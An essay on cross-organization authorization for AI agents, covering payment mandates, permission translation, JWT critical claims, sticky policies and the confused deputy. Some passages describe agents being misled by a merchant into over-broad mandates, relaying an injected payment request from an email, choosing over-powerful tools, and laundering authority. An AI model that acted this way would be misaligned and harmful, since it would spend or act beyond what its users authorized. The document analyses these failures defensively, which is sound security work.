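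No rule can do better without new information, because those 16 units belong to a plan the payer approved as one of the options. More generally, if the payer allows q switches and the amounts stay the same, the smallest achievable worst case is the sum of the 2q largest payments.

Limiting the number of switches reduced the worst case modestly compared with the cap. In simulated batches of 16 to 64 payments, a quarter of which could change, the reduction was about 10% to 17%. In another set of 760 cases, with only one changeable payment each, it was 2.7%. In the same model, checking the payer's current choice before every payment eliminates the risk, so it makes sense to ask for fresh approval when there is time.

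### What a signature does not show

Aviv and colleagues identified 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high-severity in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own. In one demonstration, a user asked for a camera costing at most $50. Misleading information from the merchant led the agent to draft a mandate that allowed payments of up to $80 to any payee. The approval screen described the extra $30 as headroom for checkout, and the user accepted. The merchant then charged $80, and all the signatures were valid.

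The researchers recommend that the trusted surface display the exact maximum, point out any missing restriction on the payee, and reject a maximum above the user's own limit. The last check works only if the trusted surface gets that limit from the user, because the agent that drafted the mandate may have gotten both figures wrong.

*From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) points out that neither AP2 nor the Agentic Commerce Protocol specifies what information a person needs to make a sound decision. Suppose a thief rents the warehouse at 12 Dock Road and convinces Birch that the goods should go there. Cedar could describe the address correctly, Maya could read it carefully and approve it, and the goods would still be stolen. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't protect an authorized person from this kind of deception.

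Asking for approval more often could make matters worse. If Maya had to approve every $40 filing fee, she would probably start clicking without reading, and her signature would not show whether she had read the request. Blackburn and colleagues argue that confirming every transaction would defeat the purpose of delegating. They would let an agent act alone within narrow limits and ask a person about exceptions, such as a new payee, a changed destination or an irreversible payment. Maya's instructions already follow this pattern.

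## Translating permissions between organizations

A signature can show Birch that nobody altered Alder's grant, but Birch still has to know what the grant allows. If the grant contains the scope "manage shipment", Birch may have no permission with that name, or may use the name for something else.

Permission names can mislead even inside one company. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, found that Google's cloud-platform.read-only scope authorizes 565 operations and that 61 of them change something, judging mainly by the type of web request each one uses. Xu could count them because Google publishes the scopes that authorize each operation. Comparing permissions by the actions they allow is safer than comparing them by name.

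### When a translation is safe

Let M_A(p) be the set of actions that permission p allows at Alder, and M_B(q) the set that permission q allows at Birch. A translation t turns an Alder permission into a Birch permission. It is safe for p if

M_B(t(p)) ⊆ M_A(p).

The translated permission allows nothing at Birch that the original didn't allow at Alder. Suppose Birch wants to translate Alder's "manage shipment" into its own "order write".

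| Action | Alder's "manage shipment" | Birch's "order write" |
|---|---|---|
| Read the shipping record | Yes | No |
| Book a carrier | Yes | Yes |
| Change the delivery address | Yes | Yes |
| Cancel the order | No | Yes |
| Edit invoices | No | Yes |

The translation has two excess actions and one missing action, so it is unsafe and also incomplete. Birch has several alternatives:

| What Birch does | Excess actions | Missing actions |
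|---|---|---|
| Grants "order write" | 2 | 1 |
| Grants nothing | 0 | 3 |
| Creates a permission for booking and address changes | 0 | 1 |
| Creates a permission for all three of Alder's actions | 0 | 0 |

Granting no permissions is safe, but it leaves the agent unable to do any work. An employee who needs the freight to move today will probably choose "order write", because adding a new permission would require changing Birch's software. The counts also weight all actions equally, although an agent that can edit invoices may do far more harm than one that can't read a record.

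If Birch has several narrow permissions, it can grant every one that allows only actions in Alder's set. As long as combining permissions allows no additional actions, these permissions together also stay within that set, so they form the single largest safe grant.

Some jobs have no single smallest grant that is sufficient. Xu tested this on the published permission tables for Google's services and for Microsoft Graph, which gives software access to Microsoft services such as Teams. For 30% to 33% of the Graph tasks and 3.2% of the Google tasks, there were at least two minimal sufficient grants, none of which contained another. For example, an agent could read project details in Google's BigQuery database with a scope that allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something, or with cloud-platform.read-only, which allows 565 operations, 61 of which change something. The better choice depends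 on whether the company worries more about exposure or about changes. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so the percentages don't measure how often real agents face this choice.

A vendor's own risk ratings may not show which of two permissions grants less access. Microsoft gives the same privilege level to two permissions that are each sufficient for the same task, though one reaches 355 endpoints and the other reaches 11. Xu suggests that vendors add intermediate permissions. For 41% to 67% of the competing pairs, the new permission would fall within an area that the vendor's list already covers. Most of the others would need a permission that combines areas the vendor keeps separate.

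### Chains of translations

Suppose t translates Alder's permissions for Birch, u translates Birch's for Cedar, and both are safe. Then the whole chain is safe:

1. Because u is safe, M_C(u(t(p))) ⊆ M_B(t(p)).
2. Because t is safe, M_B(t(p)) ⊆ M_A(p), and therefore M_C(u(t(p))) ⊆ M_A(p).

The same argument works for any number of companies, so Cedar doesn't need to learn Alder's vocabulary if every earlier translation was safe. But a safe translation can remove actions and never add them. If Birch's version omits reading the record, no later safe translation can restore it, and a long chain may end with a permission too narrow for the task.

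Now suppose Birch uses "order write" after all, and Cedar translates that into its own "amend entry", which allows cancelling orders and editing invoices. Cedar's translation is safe relative to "order write", which allows both actions, but "manage shipment" allowed neither. An auditor who checked only the mapping between Birch and Cedar would find nothing wrong. A later step could happen to remove the excess, for example if Cedar's permission covered only address changes, but Cedar can't tell without comparing the result with Alder's original set.

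The proof also assumes that the companies mean the same thing by each action. At Alder, "change the address" might apply only until a truck collects the goods, while at Birch it might also include rerouting them at sea. If someone has listed these different actions as one, the subset test gives a false answer.

A correct mapping can become unsafe even if no one edits it. For example, M_B grows if Birch adds a feature that lets holders of "order write" release goods from a warehouse, and M_A shrinks if Alder removes address changes from "manage shipment". Diaconu and colleagues list the shared meaning of scopes and claims among what companies must protect, because if that meaning drifts, decisions can violate either company's policy.

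### Five ways to translate

#### Bilateral mapping tables

The simplest method is a table in which Birch matches each Alder scope to a Birch permission. In the design by Diaconu and colleagues, the receiver looks up the right mapping by the name of the company that issued the credential. Separate tables suit business relationships because a manufacturer's agent may need different permissions at different suppliers, depending on what each partnership agreement allows.

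However, the number of tables grows quickly as more companies join. If 20 companies each translate from all the others, they need 20 × 19 = 380 tables. If they share a common vocabulary, each company needs one table into it and one out, or 40 in total. Birch can update its tables when its own software changes, but it needs Alder to report changes on Alder's side.

#### Role and attribute mapping

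Birch could instead map Alder's job roles, or attributes such as a person's department, to roles of its own. *TCloud* (2013), a proposal for cloud services, credits the IRBAC 2000 model with being the first to convert roles between domains. The mapping table is short, but each row can grant dozens of permissions. If Birch maps Alder's "logistics clerk" to its "client" role, every clerk can do whatever clients can, including actions that Birch adds later. Alder can also make the mapping too permissive by giving the clerk role to temporary staff, and mappings that run in both directions can form loops that give someone a higher role than they started with.

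Attributes need shared definitions too. Diaconu and colleagues propose five standard levels of data sensitivity, from "public" to "regulated", but Alder and Birch might still classify the same price list differently. In the draft's example, a European company states that it complies with GDPR, the EU's privacy law. An American partner has to decide whether that satisfies its own rules and can't assume the two frameworks are equivalent.

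The draft also has receivers ignore any claim they don't recognize. This is safe if the claim is a permission, because ignoring it grants nothing. But if the claim is a restriction, such as "ask before changing the address", ignoring it lets the agent do more than Alder allowed.

#### A shared vocabulary for a sector

Health care has a shared vocabulary for permissions. The standards body HL7 maintains FHIR, a common format for health records, and SMART on FHIR, which defines scopes for applications that use those records. The scope patient/Observation.rs lets an application read and search one patient's observations, such as laboratory results. The letters c, r, u, d and s stand for create, read, update, delete and search. Hospitals that use the standard share the same lists of record types and operations, so they can compare two scopes by comparing sets.

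Hospitals that use the same scopes still apply local rules about who may see which records, so the same scope can release different information at two hospitals. The scopes have also changed between versions. The first version had only "read" and "write", which the second replaced with "rs" and "cud", and software that supports only one version can't use the other without a conversion. Freight companies that wanted the same benefits would need an industry body to agree on terms like "book" and "file entry" and keep them updated.

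#### Structured authorization details

RFC 9396, a 2023 internet standard called Rich Authorization Requests, lets a client send a structured record along with scope names or instead of them. Alder's agent might ask Birch for this:

```json
{
  "type": "https://birch.example/freight-order",
  "actions": ["read", "book"],
  "identifier": "4471",
  "max_total": "2000 USD"
}
```

The "type" determines which other fields the record may contain and what they mean. RFC 9396 defines some common fields, including "actions" and "identifier", but Birch would have to define "max_total" itself. The standard provides a common format for permissions, but whoever defines each type decides what its permissions mean.

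This format suits Maya's limits much better than a scope. In the subset test, "book a carrier for $1,850" and "book a carrier for $2,050" can count as separate actions, of which only the first is in Alder's set. Software can compare the two spending limits without listing every such action. The format also makes some changes visible, because an authorization server must refuse a type it doesn't know or a record that doesn't fit the type's definition. Old requests will fail visibly if Birch redesigns the record, but they will still be accepted if Birch keeps the record and quietly widens what "book" means.

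Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that structured details are too limited because every value has to be known when the user grants permission. The format can't express "pay a quarter of my balance" before someone has looked up the balance. They conclude that in practice the user would have to confirm each call. That seems too strong for a job like Maya's, since a fixed ceiling can cover several calls. But they are right that a ceiling can allow more than the user asked for. If a user asks an agent to pay $100, a $500 limit would also let it pay $499.

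#### Mapping by a language model

A language model can read the descriptions of Alder's and Birch's permissions and propose a match, which saves someone from writing hundreds of tables. Whoever runs the model has to maintain the descriptions and test the results again when either changes.

| Method | Who maintains it | What goes wrong when a service changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral table | Usually the receiving company | A permission gains an action while the table stays the same |
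| Role or attribute mapping | The sender assigns roles and the receiver defines what they allow | One change to a role affects everyone who holds it |
| Sector vocabulary | An industry standards body | Companies use different versions or add private terms |
| Structured details | Whoever defines each type | A new format causes errors, but a new meaning may go unnoticed |
| Language model | Whoever runs the model | A new or reworded description can change the match |

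### Research on mapping policy vocabularies

Researchers have studied a similar problem with ontologies, formal vocabularies that define categories and the relations between them. *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub* (2026) describes an evaluation using more than sixty public ontologies from defense and national security. Its developers combined the output of several matching programs and had people check the results. Even human-curated mappings could be incoherent, meaning they created categories that nothing could belong to. In a related run over 1,653 pairs of ontologies, a matching program paired two categories called "Element" that had different meanings. A program that matched scopes by name could likewise pair two "order write" scopes that have different meanings.

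A shared policy language doesn't guarantee that two companies will reach the same decision either. ODRL is a web standard for writing permissions, prohibitions and duties. According to *A Policy Profile for Croissant* (2026), ODRL defines what a policy states but leaves implementers to work out how to evaluate it, and two research groups have defined evaluation in different ways. Birch and Cedar could therefore read the same ODRL policy and disagree about a request. XACML, an older standard, avoids this by also specifying how software must evaluate and combine rules.

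Sometimes the target language can't express part of the original. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) converts written policies into the input language of NIST's Policy Machine, which can't express conditions. The ordinary conversion keeps a condition as a comment, which the Policy Machine can't check, so "may change the address if Maya agrees" would in effect become "may change the address". A strict version leaves out every conditional permission, so the agent can't change the address at all. The researchers translate the rules back to find likely errors, and a person reviews the draft before anyone enforces it.

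Software can also compare the sets of permitted requests directly. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) compares how permissive a model-written cloud policy is with how permissive a correct one is, and counts the model's policy as right only if the two are equivalent. Birch could run a similar comparison on its mapping tables after every software release, if Alder gave it a precise definition of each scope.

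### From a plain-language task to permissions

Maya gave an instruction without naming any scopes, so something had to turn it into permissions before anyone could translate them. In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025) tested whether an authorization server could use a language model to check an agent's request against the user's original task. They collected 352 tools from 12 MCP servers and generated tasks that each needed one, two or three of the tools. They paired these tasks with correct and incorrect tool requests and asked GPT-4o, now an old model, whether each requested tool suited the task.

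| Tools the task needs | Correct decisions | Needed tools that the model approved |
|---|---|---|
| One | 96% | 99% |
| Two | 86% | 82% |
| Three | 72% | 57% |

The errors compound because a job can fail if the agent lacks any one of the tools it needs. If the decisions were independent, a three-tool task would lose at least one needed tool 1 − 0.57^3 ≈ 81% of the time. The measured rate was 78%. The model did better on three-tool tasks from a public dataset, making 82% of decisions correctly, apparently because those tasks described each step more explicitly.

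*CAPMAS* (2026), a later system, did much better. It trained a small model to match requests with tool descriptions, using the tasks from El Helou and colleagues and a second dataset. The model selected exactly the right set of permissions for about 91% of requests, in 17 milliseconds, from a catalogue of 3,176 tools. But the test covered only new requests for tools the system already knew. When a service changes, retraining takes about 100 minutes on one graphics processor. That is practical for a company's own tools, but Birch may not hear about a change at Cedar until something has gone wrong.

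In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose models to work out which files a task needed to read, write or execute. Even frontier models withheld access that a task required while granting access that it didn't, according to the summary in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026). Agents also tend to choose more powerful tools than they need when those tools are available. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

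Models do better when they choose from a list of grants that are all sufficient. Xu gave six frontier models lists of this kind and asked them to choose the grant that added the least authority. In 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, the chosen grant contained no smaller sufficient grant. But in 22.1%, another option on the list was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

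PAuth, a system by Sharma and colleagues, avoids translating permission names by having the user sign the task itself. Every server receives the task's text and works out which calls to expect. A language model at each server translates the task into a restricted form of code, and ordinary software then extracts the rules for that server's tools. If the task is to pay a quarter of a $1,200 credit card balance, the user's bank expects a payment of exactly $300 to the card company. The bank checks the balance using a value that the card company signed, so the agent can't invent one. If the agent tries to pay $301, the bank asks the user.

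The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing an amount or a recipient. It stopped all 634 calls. With the original wording, only 71 tasks finished without asking the user, because the others left out details or referred to information elsewhere. After the researchers rewrote the vague tasks, all 100 finished without further approval. These results are excellent, but they apply to tasks whose wording determines almost every value. "Use the cheapest carrier under $2,000" would probably work, but "Find a suitable carrier" would require asking Maya, because the servers can't predict the agent's choice. Cedar would also have to read Maya's whole instruction, including her spending limit, and the servers would need descriptions of one another's tools before the job began.

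Human review offers some protection against a model's mistakes. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes converting plain-language limits into structured permissions that people can inspect and audit. However, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but reviewers who approve so many probably won't catch every error.

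Fixed limits are more dependable. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) looks up the most that an agent's department may ever hold, and no later step can exceed that ceiling. Birch could use its mapping table for Alder in the same way and let a model choose permissions only from within it. If c is the table's translation of "manage shipment" and m is the model's choice for order 4471, then

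M_B(m) ⊆ M_B(c) ⊆ M_A("manage shipment").

As long as the table is safe, a bad choice by the model can't give the agent any permission that "manage shipment" didn't allow. It can still give the agent too few permissions for the job, or more than Maya intended, and signing the grant wouldn't fix either error. If the model included address changes in the grant, every later check could succeed and Maya might never be asked about them.

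## Whether upstream restrictions bind the receiver

Suppose Alder and Birch have translated every permission correctly, and Alder's signed grant reaches Cedar with all four of Maya's restrictions. Saying that Cedar "must honor" them could mean three things. Cedar's software might reject any request that breaks a restriction. A standard that Cedar follows might require it to. Or Cedar might have promised to, perhaps because Birch passes its contractual duties on to subcontractors. Alder needs to know which one it is getting, because Cedar's software may not enforce what a standard requires or what Cedar has promised.

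### Who can check each of Maya's restrictions

| Restriction | Who can see a violation | Who can prevent one |
|---|---|---|
| Ship only order 4471 | Each company, in the requests it receives | Each company, by refusing work on other orders |
| Spend at most $2,000, including duties | Only a company that sees every charge | Birch, if all the charges go through it; Cedar, for its own charges |
| Share only that order's shipping record | Each company, for what it sends; nobody upstream, for what the recipient does next | Alder, by withholding its other records; after that, whoever holds a copy |
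| Ask before changing the delivery address | The company that makes the change | The same company, by waiting for Maya's approval |

Cedar can't enforce the spending limit alone, even though it looks like the easiest restriction to enforce. If Birch has already charged $1,400 for freight, a $1,900 customs bill is still within the $2,000 limit in Alder's grant, but it brings the total to $3,300. Cedar needs either a smaller limit of $600 or a record of what Birch has spent. Cedar may have to classify the goods before anyone knows the exact duties. If they come to $700, which is more than the $600 left, Cedar should stop and ask.

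Alder can enforce part of the restriction on records by sending Birch only the record for order 4471. But Cedar needs that record to file the customs entry. Once Cedar has a copy, it could sell it to one of Alder's competitors without sending Alder or Birch a request that either could refuse.

The other three restrictions limit actions, so Cedar can check each request against the limit before acting. A restriction on later use of data applies for as long as a copy exists, and nobody upstream can observe whether Cedar complies. Cedar's own software might enforce the restriction, for example by blocking outgoing messages that contain the record, but Alder would have to trust Cedar's claim that it does.

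### What happens to a restriction that Cedar doesn't recognize

Suppose Alder adds a "do not share onward" claim to its grant:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.alder.example",
  "aud": "https://auth.cedar.example",
  "order": "4471",
  "no_onward_sharing": true
}
```

Cedar's software has no rule for "no_onward_sharing". The grant is a JSON Web Token (JWT), the usual format for signed tokens. *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) requires software to ignore any claim it doesn't understand, unless the application has a different rule. Cedar would therefore verify Alder's signature, accept the grant, ignore the restriction, and log a valid token with no error.

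The JWT standard is stricter about some of the claims it defines. For example, a receiver must reject a token whose "aud" claim names a different audience. This works because the standard gives every developer the same definition of "aud", whereas Alder invented "no_onward_sharing" and the standard doesn't define it.

Earlier drafts of the JWT standard required software to understand every claim when it used a token for security. During the working group's debate, Brian Campbell wrote to the OAuth mailing list that many services process the claims they know and pass the rest to the application as extra information about the user. He expected many developers to ignore the requirement. The final default lets a company add a claim to its tokens without breaking every service that reads them.

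A signed token also has a header, which normally describes the signature. Jones (2015), in *JSON Web Signature (JWS)*, defines a header field called "crit" (critical), which lists other header fields that the receiver must understand. If the receiver doesn't understand and support one of them, the token is invalid. But "crit" can list only header fields, so Alder can't use it to mark an ordinary claim as critical. Alder would have to put the restriction in the header:

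```json
{
  "alg": "ES256",
  "crit": ["no_onward_sharing"],
  "no_onward_sharing": true
}
```

Cedar's software should now reject the grant.

Certificates work in a similar way. Under *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), each extension, or additional field, in a certificate is either critical or noncritical. Software must reject a certificate that contains a critical extension it doesn't recognize or can't process, but it may ignore an unfamiliar noncritical extension. A critical extension might limit the names that another organization can vouch for.

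*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) needs no such marking because it requires authorization servers to refuse any type or field they don't know. If Birch's agent added "no_onward_sharing" to a request for permission to file an entry, Cedar's authorization server would return an error instead of a token.

However, this rule covers only requests to the authorization server. A different program at Cedar may receive the finished token, and RFC 9396 lets each company decide how that program processes the details. If the program doesn't recognize the "authorization_details" claim, the ordinary JWT rule is to ignore it entirely.

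| Where Alder's restriction appears | What Cedar's software should do if it doesn't recognize it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary claim in a JWT | Ignore it and accept the token |
| Header field that "crit" doesn't list | Ignore it and accept the token |
| Header field that "crit" lists | Reject the token |
| Noncritical certificate extension | It may ignore the extension |
| Critical certificate extension | Reject the certificate |
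| Type or field in an RFC 9396 request | Refuse to issue a token |

Software doesn't always follow these rules. OSV's *CVE-2026-32597* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, reports that PyJWT, a Python library for handling JWTs, accepted tokens with unknown critical fields before version 2.12.0. It rates the flaw as high severity, 7.5 out of 10. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59420* (2025) describes the same flaw in another Python library, Authlib, and warns that when a company uses several libraries, some could accept a token that others reject. If two of Cedar's services used different libraries, Alder's restriction might block a request to one service and have no effect at the other.

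Software can also implement only part of a restriction. *Lack of clarity in X.509* (2008), a mailing-list message about the certificate standard, describes tests in which browsers responded differently to critical extensions. It raises the question of what a browser should do if it recognizes an extension but has implemented only some of its options. Cedar would face the same question if it could enforce "do not share onward" for email but not for its backups.

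### Controlling data after another company has it

Researchers were working on this problem long before AI agents. Under originator control (ORCON), the recipient of a document may not pass it on without permission from the organization that produced it. In *Implementation Considerations for the Typed Access Matrix Model in a Distributed Environment*, Sandhu and Suri (1992) show how to express this policy in a formal model of who holds which rights to which objects, and consider how to run the model on a network of computers. Such a system can control copies only on computers that apply its rules. If a Cedar employee can open the record in a program that doesn't apply them, the employee can copy and send the text.

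Usage control covers what recipients do with data as well as who may receive it. The rules can include duties, such as deleting a record after 30 days. According to FIDIS, a European research network on identity, EPAL, a language for company privacy policies, can express duties but has no technical mechanism to enforce them. To enforce such a duty, Alder would need software at Cedar that monitors every use of the record and that Cedar can't turn off. A customs broker with hundreds of clients is unlikely to agree to that for each of them.

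Sticky policies are rules attached to the data itself. Pearson and Casassa Mont, in *Sticky Policies*, credit Karjoth and colleagues with the idea that people's privacy preferences should travel with their data. They add encryption, so that a receiver can't read the data without first dealing with the policy. A "trust authority", which the sender chooses, controls the decryption key. For Alder's shipping record, the procedure would be:

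1. Alder's software writes the policy, creates a secret key, and encrypts the record with that key.
2. It encrypts the secret key and a hash of the policy so that only the trust authority can read them, then signs the result.
3. Cedar receives the encrypted record with its policy and sends the policy and the encrypted key to the trust authority.
4. The trust authority checks whether Cedar meets the conditions, perhaps by consulting a blacklist or verifying Cedar's software remotely. It may require Cedar to sign a promise to comply, which it logs.
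5. The trust authority sends Cedar the secret key and the hash. Cedar confirms that the policy is unchanged and decrypts the record.

If Birch didn't need to read the record, it could pass the encrypted version to Cedar without getting the key. A company that passes data on can also add its own constraints to the earlier ones.

Before step 5, the trust authority can enforce the policy by refusing to release the key. Afterwards, Cedar has an ordinary readable record. If Cedar breaks its promise, the log can help prove what it agreed to, but nobody can retrieve the copies. Casassa Mont, Pearson and Bramhall acknowledged this limit in *Towards Accountable Management of Privacy and Identity Information* (2003), calling the enforcement in their earlier approach "strong but not impregnable".

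The arrangement also requires a lot of setup. In the main version, every participant needs a certified key, and Cedar needs software that can process the packages and contact the trust authority. Pearson and Casassa Mont expect the added protection to justify the expense only in some cases, mainly those where protection matters most or a business partner is willing to help.

One part of the design would be useful even without the encryption. Senders choose from policies that the receiving organizations define, rather than writing their own. In one version, each service publishes a list of the policies it supports. If Cedar's list didn't include "do not share onward", Alder would find out before it sent the record.

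### Whether Cedar can apply its own rules

Cedar has good reasons not to take orders from a manufacturer it has never dealt with. It owns its systems, answers to the customs authorities for the entries it files, and may lose money if someone misuses its account with them. RFC 9396 also leaves the receiver in control, since the receiver's authorization server can issue a token that allows less than the client requested. Obeying every instruction in a signed grant would also be unsafe, since a dishonest sender could include "do not log this request".

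But if receivers could disregard restrictions, a grant would restrict very little after one hop. Alder agreed to spend $2,000. If Cedar could accept Alder's signature as permission but drop the $2,000 limit, Birch could spend up to its own $50,000 limit in Maya's name. Each additional company could drop another condition. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes a similar danger in chains of AI agents. If each agent acts as an "unthinking router" and carries out any request that doesn't break a fixed rule, small departures from the user's intent can spread down the chain.

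I think these arguments are compatible.

 

Cedar's autonomy entitles it to refuse the job or do less than Alder allows, but not to use Alder's permission without the conditions, because Alder never gave an unconditional permission. Cedar could instead ignore Alder's grant and do the work on Birch's account. Alder's limits would then bind only Birch, and Cedar couldn't cite Alder's approval if Alder later disputed the charge.

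Cedar can stay within both the upstream grant and its local rules by performing only the actions that both allow.

- **Stricter local rule (L ⊆ U):** Cedar can simply follow its own rule. If it caps jobs like this at $1,500, every charge it accepts is also below Alder's $2,000.
- **Looser local rule (L ⊄ U):** Some actions that Cedar allows are outside Alder's grant. If Cedar's cap is $10,000 and it checks nothing else, it will accept a $6,000 charge that Alder prohibited.

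A stricter local rule never conflicts with an upstream limit, because Cedar can always comply with a limit by doing less. Duties, however, can conflict. If Alder wants Cedar to delete the record after 30 days and the law requires Cedar to keep it for five years, Cedar can't do both. It has to refuse the record unless Alder changes the condition first.

### Refusing what Cedar can't understand or enforce

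Cedar should therefore refuse any grant that contains a restriction Cedar doesn't understand or can't enforce in its own systems. Reece already requires this for rules like Maya's about the delivery address, and warns that otherwise the newest kind of restriction would become the weakest link.

Cedar's agent uses a language model, so it could probably understand "do not share onward" without a formal definition. But the agent may not control Cedar's backups, its employees' email, or another agent that opens the record next week. Even if Cedar can enforce the restriction, Alder can't observe whether it does. Alder should still send only the details that Cedar needs for the customs entry.

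This rule makes some legitimate calls fail. Mozilla's developers had a similar problem about 20 years ago, when their security library rejected certificates with critical policy extensions because it couldn't yet process them. The standard required this, but many Korean certificate authorities used those extensions, reportedly because of government rules. In *Allow NSS to import certs with unsupported critical extensions*, the developer Nelson expected full support to take about another year and proposed a three-line change to make the library ignore the extensions in the meantime. A colleague objected, and the team instead let the library store the certificates but still reject them at validation. Nelson later posted a patch that offered the workaround as an option, explaining that "sometimes we have to do things to keep the lights on". Companies that lose business because of failed calls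 may be just as tempted to turn the check off.

Failures become more common as restrictions and companies are added. Suppose each company has a 95% chance of supporting any given restriction. If Birch and Cedar must both support all four of Maya's restrictions, the chance that the job fails is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%. If each company's chance is 99% instead, about 8% of jobs fail. These percentages are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that support for one restriction is independent of support for the others, both within and between companies. In practice, a company that adopted a shared vocabulary would probably gain support for several restrictions at once.

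Birch's agent could avoid many failed calls by checking what a broker supports before sending it a job. RFC 9396 lets an authorization server publish the types it accepts, but developers have to learn what a valid request looks like elsewhere, such as from documentation. The IETF working draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation* (2026) would let software get that information directly. Birch's agent could then look for a broker that supports all of Maya's restrictions. If it found none, Maya would have to decide whether to relax a restriction or clear the goods some other way.

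## Gaining permissions through another organization's agent

Birch's agent can ask Cedar to clear order 4471 and charge the work to Birch's own account. It doesn't have to look for a broker that supports all of Maya's restrictions. Suppose Cedar offers same-day clearance for $6,000 and Birch's agent accepts.

| Who checks | What the company checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | May the purchasing agent hire Birch for up to $2,000? | Yes |
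| Birch | Is Alder a client, and may the freight agent use the account at Cedar? | Yes |
| Cedar | Is Birch's credential valid? | Yes |
| Cedar | Is $6,000 within the account's $50,000 limit? | Yes |

Each company answers its own question correctly, but the charge still exceeds Maya's $2,000 limit. Cedar tests whether a charge c satisfies c ≤ $50,000, when it should test whether c ≤ min($2,000, $50,000). It therefore accepts every charge above $2,000 and up to $50,000, all of which it should refuse.

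This is authority laundering, and it can happen without anyone intending it. Birch's agent might have read "urgent" in the order notes and picked the fastest service. Or an Alder employee who isn't allowed to spend more than $2,000 might have written "urgent" because they knew how Birch's agent would react. Cedar receives the same request either way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, warns of failures that emerge between agents and that no single organization's controls can address.

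### The confused deputy

Programmers met this problem on a single computer in the 1970s. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes what happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, kept statistics on how customers used the programming language. Tymshare let it save them in the compiler's own directory, which also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

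Hardy rejects several simple repairs. The compiler can't reject every output file outside the user's directory, because users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It can't reject output files in its own directory either, because someone with legitimate access might want them there. A special rule for the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. After that, the compiler had authority from both the user and Tymshare, but couldn't specify which one the operating system should apply to each file.

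Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two sets of permissions. Some applications soon needed more than two sets, and other kinds of permission had nothing to do with files. Hardy prefers capabilities, references that both identify a resource and give permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of the file's name. A user who couldn't write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

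Like the compiler, Birch's agent has authority from two sources, $2,000 from Alder and $50,000 from Birch. A charge to Birch's account doesn't show which authority the agent meant to use. If Cedar had to charge the work against a grant from Alder, the grant would function much like a capability.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) formally defines a confused deputy as a deputy D that holds a permission p and uses it as a result of a request from a user U who lacks p. The definition doesn't depend on intent, so it covers both the innocent and fraudulent versions of the $6,000 charge.

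Read literally, it also covers a lot of ordinary business. Alder can't file customs entries itself, so it needs a broker. For services like Cedar's, p has to mean permission to have something done, rather than to do it personally. Alder is allowed to have an entry filed for order 4471, but it hasn't agreed to have $6,000 spent on it. The distinction matters less in the example in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), where an employee who can't open the personnel database asks an agent that can to list everyone's salary. An employee who isn't allowed to read the salaries presumably isn't allowed to have an agent list them either.

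### When the deputy is a language model

Surapani and colleagues list three differences between Hardy's case and an AI agent's. First, Tymshare's compiler treated the same command the same way every time, so engineers could in principle find the instruction at fault, whereas a language model's decision depends on the wording of everything in its input and partly on chance. Second, authority is spread over more parties, including users, operators, other agents and outside services. Third, the harmful request can be inside a document or email that the agent reads, so the person using the agent may know nothing about it.

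In one example, a user authorizes an agent to summarize invoices from an inbox. One of the emails contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user gave it permission only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

Capabilities help less with Birch's agent than they did with the compiler. The compiler's programmer could write code that always used the user's capability for debugging output and the compiler's own for statistics. But Birch's agent chooses which authority to use each time, and the text it reads can influence that choice.

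*Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) proposes tying authority to the history of a request. While handling Alder's job, Birch's agent could use only the permissions that came with that job, even if it held others. This would stop the agent from mixing the two sources of authority within one job. But the agent could still start a separate job in Birch's name and charge the $6,000 there. The paper acknowledges this gap and compares it to Hardy's compiler overwriting the billing file as if doing its own housekeeping.

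### Paths that lead back to the first organization

A user can also gain permissions at their own organization by going through another one. Gong and Qian, in *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*, studied this in the 1990s, when organizations were starting to connect their databases. They set out two principles:

- **Autonomy:** if a system allowed an access before the organizations connected, it must still allow it afterwards.
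- **Security:** if a system denied an access before they connected, it must still deny it afterwards, even by an indirect route.

In their model, an arrow from u to v means that u can use whatever v can reach. Each organization has its own arrows, and administrators add links between organizations. The combined system is secure if, for any u and v in the same organization,

u reaches v in the combined system ⇔ u reached v in that organization alone.

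The model also lets administrators forbid particular accesses between organizations.

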